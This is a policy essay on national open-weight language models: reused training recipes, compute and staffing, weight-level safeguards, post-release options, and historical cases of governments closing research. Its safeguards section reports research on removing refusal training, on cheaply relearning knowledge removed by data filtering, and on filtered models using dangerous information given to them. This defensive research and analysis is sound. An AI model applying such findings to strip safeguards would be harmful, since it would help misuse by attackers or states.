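A government can save far more by continuing from published weights or checkpoints than by starting from scratch. The Swiss did this themselves for version 1.5. If computing rises in proportion to the number of tokens, training the 70-billion-parameter model on an extra 2 trillion tokens took about 13% as much computing as the original 15 trillion, or roughly 800,000 GPU hours.

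Japan's LLM-jp-4, a national project, borrowed heavily from earlier releases. Liu and colleagues based one model's design on Meta's Llama 2 and the other's on Alibaba's Qwen3, and took some training settings from DeepSeek and from OLMoE, a fully open model. To replace the FineWeb-Edu dataset, they reused its published instructions and 450,000 sample documents but graded the documents with a different model. They offer their paper as a reference for other countries' sovereign models.

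Most of what they borrowed came from companies and research groups, so losing one national recipe would hardly have delayed them. That would change if a public project got close to the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong weights but not full recipes, so a fully open national model of similar strength would add little for an individual attacker and perhaps a great deal for a rival state. That state could use the recipe to train a model without any of the original safeguards and keep it secret, so outsiders could not test it.

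To prevent this spread, a government would have to withhold the recipe as well as the weights, and it still couldn't withhold what its engineers know. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* describes a July 2025 summit in Geneva attended by around 50 organisations working on open models and trustworthy AI. Researchers also change jobs, taking with them practical experience that papers leave out.

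### Chips, money and staff

Even a complete recipe is useless without a supercomputer. The Swiss trained Apertus on 4,096 chips, out of nearly 11,000 in their national machine, Alps. At that scale, the final run's 6 million GPU hours take about 61 days:

6,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1,465 hours ≈ 61 days

A country with 256 of the same chips would need about two years and eight months, even if nothing broke down, and its model would be badly out of date before it was finished.

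The project also needed about 20 research staff for six months and part-time work from some 80 others. They could draw on the wider Swiss AI Initiative, which EPFL describes as having more than 800 researchers and over 20 million GPU hours a year. Joshua Tan, whose Public AI project hosts Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier that most countries have neither the capacity nor the interest to build a large model with their own resources.

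Hosting a model also takes compute, though much less than training it. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the project set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours, on 20 clusters in at least five countries, to offer Apertus to the public. That is about 2% of the GPU hours used in the final training run.

Switzerland had all these advantages, yet Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version of Apertus came out about two years behind the best American models. Published know-how can probably help a well-equipped country reach Apertus's level sooner, but it can't provide the computing power needed to catch up with the leaders. A near-frontier recipe would most help states that have already bought the chips but lack experienced people to use them.

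### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Swiss AI provides no filter for Apertus 1.5's answers, and people running their own copies could ignore one anyway. Any lasting protection has to be built into the weights before the developer uploads them.

Users can easily undo refusal training, which leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore tried removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

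#### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, all with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training. One model was trained on the full dataset, and the others on versions without text related to biological threats.

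A program first searched every document for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens. In the strictest version, the team removed every document with at least two such terms, which was about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and the team kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

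The team tested the models with biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models scored at about chance level when they were given no answer options. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. The protection also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, so a hospital or newspaper that adapted a national model in this way wouldn't undo the safeguard by accident.

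#### What later studies found

Stephen Casper, one of the study's leaders, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Later work doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models of up to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them but about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size. But people with the missing data could restore the lost ability, at a computing cost of only about $80 even for the largest model. The team includes members of the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the first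 study.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing, if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the data would be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in material and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who has no specialist data, but a state with a biology programme would have plenty of such data.

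Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that removing harmful information doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

A more encouraging result comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), an EPFL study that used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to a fifth of all tokens. They also used some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 20 times as much medical text as a model protected by filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so the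 method may work better on larger ones.

The absolute amount was still small, about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. The method also somewhat reduced the models' ability in biology, which developers of a national model would presumably want to keep. Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, would be an obvious model to try the method on at full size.

#### What filtering can't prevent

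A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the relevant passage, the models answered well. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination they tested withstood every attack.

Filtering training data also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing harmful behaviour. A model doesn't need rare facts to produce insults or agree to a harmful request, and earlier studies found that removing toxic text from the data sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

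Filtering would probably be harder to use against hacking than against biological misuse. The experiments removed specialised facts found in a fairly small share of documents, whereas finding a software flaw depends largely on understanding ordinary code. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking might leave a model that can't program. South Korea's cybersecurity consortium couldn't use this approach because it wants its model to learn how to attack.

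Training data for national models is also harder to filter when it covers many languages. O'Brien and colleagues cite the web's many languages as one reason large datasets are difficult to clean. A list of suspicious English terms won't catch a Thai or Latvian document on the same subject, and Apertus was trained on more than 1,000 languages. Its developers would need filters that work in at least the languages with substantial scientific literature.

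Filtering training data conflicts with full openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. A public project that did the same could still describe its filter and publish the rest of its data, but not everything it had collected.

A public developer should probably filter, since it takes few resources and makes some misuse harder. But the evidence isn't strong enough to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without the filter.

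### What a developer can do afterwards

Nobody can recall a published model, and nobody has a full list of its copies. Yet a model can become more dangerous after release if someone builds better software around it or collects specialist data that didn't exist when the assessors tested it. The developer then has only the options below.

| What the developer can do | Who benefits | Who is left out |
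|---|---|---|
| Publish a corrected version | Users who follow the project and update | People who prefer or need the old version |
| Warn registered users by email | People who downloaded from the official page | People who got a copy elsewhere |
| Ask hosting services to switch versions | Their customers, often without doing anything | Anyone running a private copy |
| Ask other developers to rebuild their derivatives | Users of well-known derivatives | Users of private or abandoned ones |

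Swiss AI promises new weights at least twice a year. That will require a faster pace, because almost eleven months passed between the first Apertus and version 1.5. Zingg and colleagues warn that a reliable correction may also take a lot of new training.

Corrections don't pass automatically to derivatives either. AI Singapore built its version on the September 2025 Apertus, and the small Apertus models were distilled from the same model. If the Swiss found a serious flaw in it and released a corrected successor, AI Singapore would have to repeat its training on the new model, and the Swiss would have to distil the small models again. AI Singapore could do this fairly easily because it kept and published its training examples. The owner of a private derivative might never hear about the flaw.

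## When states closed research they had paid for

A developer can do little once a model is released, so a government that wanted to close a national model would have to act before the weights were uploaded. No government is known to have done this with a language model it paid for. Governments have tried to close other kinds of research, and the best-documented attempts concern nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu. Most examples are American, partly because the United States paid for so much of the world's research after 1940.

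### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and groups there and in Paris soon began working on it, according to *Nuclear fission*, a history from the American Institute of Physics.

A bomb would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep any such result from Germany. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a concerted attempt that spring to restrict what outsiders could learn about chain reactions. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but France's foremost nuclear physicist, Frédéric Joliot, refused. Henry Smyth's official history,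 *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been submitted before all the Americans joined the agreement. In April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

The physicists had more success a year later, after war had broken out in Europe. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Editors began sending it papers they were unsure about publishing, even though nobody could punish them for ignoring it. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* still published the discovery of element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium, and British physicists complained.

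Keeping fission research secret may have slowed Germany's reactor work. Fermi and Szilard had found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but they did not publish the measurement. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a poor result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In the Soviet Union the secrecy backfired. The physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British papers on fission had stopped, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

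The US government had paid for almost none of this early research. Its first contribution, in 1940, was about $6,000. So the scientists were the first to keep their work secret, and the government took control of the secrecy as it began to fund the research.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the wartime secrecy permanent. It let a new Atomic Energy Commission regulate "restricted data", a category that Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* calls new and sweeping. The category covered information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power. It applied from the moment someone had an idea, no matter who had paid for the work, unless the commission declared the information safe to publish.

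Many former Manhattan Project scientists objected that there was no secret to keep, since Soviet physicists could discover the same facts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain had contributed to the wartime project, but the act cut off its access, so it built its own bomb by 1952. The law delayed capable states by a few years at most. It probably slowed everyone else more, mainly because the commission also controlled the uranium and plutonium.

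Even this law worked badly once similar information was public. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had put the article together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information.

### Cryptography

In the early 1970s, government agencies did nearly all serious research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system built on that idea. Both groups had federal grants, and the US Navy provided part of the MIT group's money.

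The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the publisher of several journals that printing cryptography papers might violate arms-export law. Hellman presented his students' work at a conference anyway. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee with a federal research grant. The government withdrew the order within months, after his university and the press protested.

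The NSA then asked for cooperation. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida was the only member to dissent. Many researchers complied, and the agency seldom asked for changes. In 1989 it objected to a paper on cipher design by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company agreed not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

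Britain kept the same ideas secret much more successfully. Mathematicians at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, had worked out equivalents of both the Stanford and MIT methods by 1974, and the government didn't acknowledge this until 1997. But the secrecy achieved very little, because the Americans had published both methods by 1978.

In the 1990s the United States tried to control encryption software by classing strong encryption as a munition under export law. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

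Foreign competition weakened the controls at least as much. By 1999 a survey had found more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could sell only less secure versions of their own products to many of the same customers. That year an appeals panel also ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech, though the full court agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials.

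The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by some years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened settings that the controls had led to in the 1990s, and that attackers could exploit them.

### The directive that left only classification

During the early disputes over cryptography, American officials also worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from university research. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that much technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication had played a minor part. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

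The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, agencies use classification. An agency has to decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and should review its grants periodically afterwards. It can't impose other restrictions on unclassified results unless a statute provides for them.

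*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called that last exception a loophole because export-control laws are statutes. The loophole later affected satellite researchers. According to COGR, an association of American research universities, Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's control to the stricter arms-export rules while NSDD-189 was still in force.

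The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concludes that the directive's framework "has largely persisted". Newer American rules mostly deal with researchers' foreign ties and funding rather than restrict what they publish.

NSDD-189 protects openness by discouraging agencies from closing research. An agency that classifies a project loses the foreign students, the journal articles and most of the academics. But the directive has no intermediate option, such as sharing a result only with vetted laboratories, and this became a problem with bird flu research.

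### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone could learn from the papers how to start a pandemic.

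In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, made a nonbinding recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers' conclusions without the methods and mutations. Flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for what became a year, and both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

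They didn't find a workable way to share the research only with the people who needed it. It was unclassified, many of those people worked abroad, and nobody had agreed on who would vet them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made clearer that the altered virus hadn't killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by June.

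The Netherlands had a stronger legal tool, export control. The government required Fouchier to get a licence before sending his paper to an American journal, even though EU law exempts basic research from these controls. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence, so the government never tested whether it could have stopped the paper.

After this dispute the United States put more effort into deciding which experiments to fund. It introduced reviews of risky research in 2012, paused funding for some virus experiments in 2014, and resumed it in 2017 with extra review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes much further by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline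 proposals. Researchers who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

In July, NIH announced in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that affected projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. CIDRAP expected those requirements in mid-November (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban covers such broad categories that it will make the country worse at handling outbreaks.

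The policy leaves publication mostly to the journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A university could therefore train and publish a model that suggests alterations to a virus without losing its grant, even though it could lose the grant for making those alterations in the laboratory.

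### The NSA's request to AI companies

Cryptography research became an issue again in late 2026, this time at private companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal it.

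VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. In *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Faisal (2026) relays a Reuters report that all three had, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Anthropic (2026) mentioned no pause in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The two companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also defended looking for such weaknesses, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

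This research was privately funded, so the episode shows how a state might act under pressure but not what it would do with a national model. NSDD-189 didn't apply. American classification rules normally cover only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, which helps explain why officials made a request. They may want firmer powers, since Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking research in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings.

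Companies also find it easier than academics did in 1977 to agree to keep a discovery private, because they can still sell their other products, whereas a university researcher who can't publish has little to show for the work. The government and the companies treated secrecy as a short-term measure. Both urged everyone to switch to newer encryption standards that don't have these weaknesses, and the two companies moved their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027.

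### Research that stayed open or became more open

The Human Genome Project, funded largely by the American government and Britain's Wellcome Trust, released its data openly instead. In 1996 its leaders agreed to put new DNA sequences in public databases within 24 hours, without waiting for a journal article, and the main funders made rapid release a condition of their grants. When a company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome first and charge for access to its data, the public project sped up and stayed open. The competition strengthened the case for openness, because the public sequence ensured that no one could own the only copy.

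In 2008 researchers showed that they could detect whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled dataset, so NIH began requiring applications for access to such data. In 2025 NIH barred users in China and several other countries from its restricted databases. The funders closed only the data that exposed identifiable people, and the reference genome is still free to all.

The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide forces and weapons, but it still became more open. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised the signal to civilian users. The military deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres until President Clinton ordered it to stop in May 2000. By then the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the added error, and Europe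 was planning a rival system.

The United States could open GPS to civilians because it kept control of the system. It still runs the satellites, reserves encrypted signals for its forces and can jam the civilian signal in a war zone. GPS is therefore much more like a national model behind a free API than one with published weights.

### The conditions that went with closure

Four conditions recur in the cases where closure lasted: the research had a clear military use, few groups were able to do it, a body had the legal power to restrict it, and the controls applied before publication.

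| Case | Clear military use | Few capable groups | Legal power to close | Control before publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Suspected | No, several in rival countries | No | No | Open |
| Fission research, 1940–45 | Yes | Yes within the Allied countries | Only once the state took over | Mostly | Closed, apart from spying |
| Nuclear weapons data from 1946 | Yes | Yes at first | Yes | Yes | Closed, but other states caught up |
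| Academic cryptography from 1977 | Yes | Yes, but growing | Disputed | Rarely | Mostly open |
| Encryption exports, 1990s | Yes | No | Yes | No | Controls relaxed in 2000 |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Disputed | Yes | Not for the advisory board | Yes | Published in full |
| Human Genome Project | No | Yes | Funders used it to require release | Not attempted | Open |
| GPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the signal | Opened in stages |

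GPS met all four conditions and was opened anyway, so the conditions seem to make closure possible but not inevitable. The sample is also small, and it is biased because research that a government closes completely, as Britain did for more than 20 years, stays out of the historical record until the government discloses it.

#### Military use

Most national models have no clear military use. A government could classify Apertus, but it would gain a mediocre translation tool for its army and lose the cantons, newsrooms and companies that now use the model. Secrecy does more harm when applied to a general-purpose tool than to a bomb design, which has hardly any civilian users.

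LG's planned attacking model is the obvious exception, since armies and intelligence agencies would use it to break into networks. South Korea's frontier programme comes next, because officials already call a competitive model a strategic asset. A future model with hazardous biological capabilities would be more like the H5N1 research, because the main fear would be terrorism or an accident, and health researchers would have a strong claim to use it.

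#### Few groups able to do the work

The comparison fails most clearly on control over publication. American and British editors could hide a good deal in 1940 because much of the relevant work passed through their journals. No government or group of editors has that position in AI. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models stronger than almost any national one, and Motif came within ten points of Kimi K3 with fewer than 30 people. If Switzerland closed Apertus tomorrow, it would be keeping secret what anyone could read elsewhere, as Britain was in 1978.

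Far fewer groups can train a model at the frontier. A state that had trained a model well ahead of every downloadable one would be in a position closer to that of the United States in 1945, though its lead would probably be shorter. The Soviet Union took four years to build its own atomic bomb, while UK AISI estimated that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Keeping a hazardous model closed might therefore delay others by less than a year.

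A delay of a few months can still be useful. The companies that found weaknesses in encryption are using that time to replace it, and Z.ai used two weeks to warn software maintainers. A delay helps less against biological weapons because software patches can't protect people, and a new vaccine may take longer than the delay.

Language models also have no good equivalent of uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission could use its control of uranium to slow other countries that understood the physics. Governments can restrict the chips needed to train a large model, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips, and people all over the world already have them.

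#### Legal power

No country has a law like the Atomic Energy Act for language models, so no government has a general power to treat a model's weights as secret from the moment a team trains them.

A funder can restrict research by withholding money. The biosecurity board could only advise the journals, but NIH could stop paying for the experiments. A ministry could likewise refuse to fund a model trained to attack networks, or require the developer to leave virology papers out of its training data. This works only while the developer needs state support. Naver supplies most of the chips for the Korean cybersecurity models and could probably continue without the 256 that the state provides.

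Classification would be a poor fit for most European projects. OpenEuroLLM's 20 organisations employ researchers of many nationalities in several countries, who would need security clearances to keep working on the model. Under an American-style rule, the funder would also have to consider classification before awarding the grant, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

#### Control before publication

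National models are easier to contain than the research in most of the historical cases. Fouchier had described his results at a conference months before the board saw his paper, and a few pages of methods can spread by email. Model weights stay on a small number of servers until someone uploads them, and a colleague who has heard about the model can't reproduce them from memory.

Full openness weakens that control. If a team publishes checkpoints during training, along with its data and code, others may already have most of what they need by the time a test reveals a problem. A government that might want to close a model would have to stop those releases before it had any evidence of danger.

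Flyorov worked out what the Americans were doing from an absence of papers. A rival intelligence service could likewise learn something from a public project that misses its release date and stops answering questions. A delay would reveal less if the project sometimes delayed releases for routine testing.

#### What a weights file adds

A government that got an idea from a physics paper in 1940 still had to build reactors and enrichment plants to use it. Published weights are a finished product, so withholding the weights of the most advanced model protects more than withholding a paper did.

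Encryption software in the 1990s is the closest match, since it was also a finished product that people could copy for free and that foreigners could make for themselves. Export controls failed to contain PGP, and governments that try to close a trailing model should expect a similar result. The spread of strong encryption turned out well for most people because it mainly protects its users. But that is no evidence that the world would be fine if controls failed to contain a model that is unusually good at attacks.
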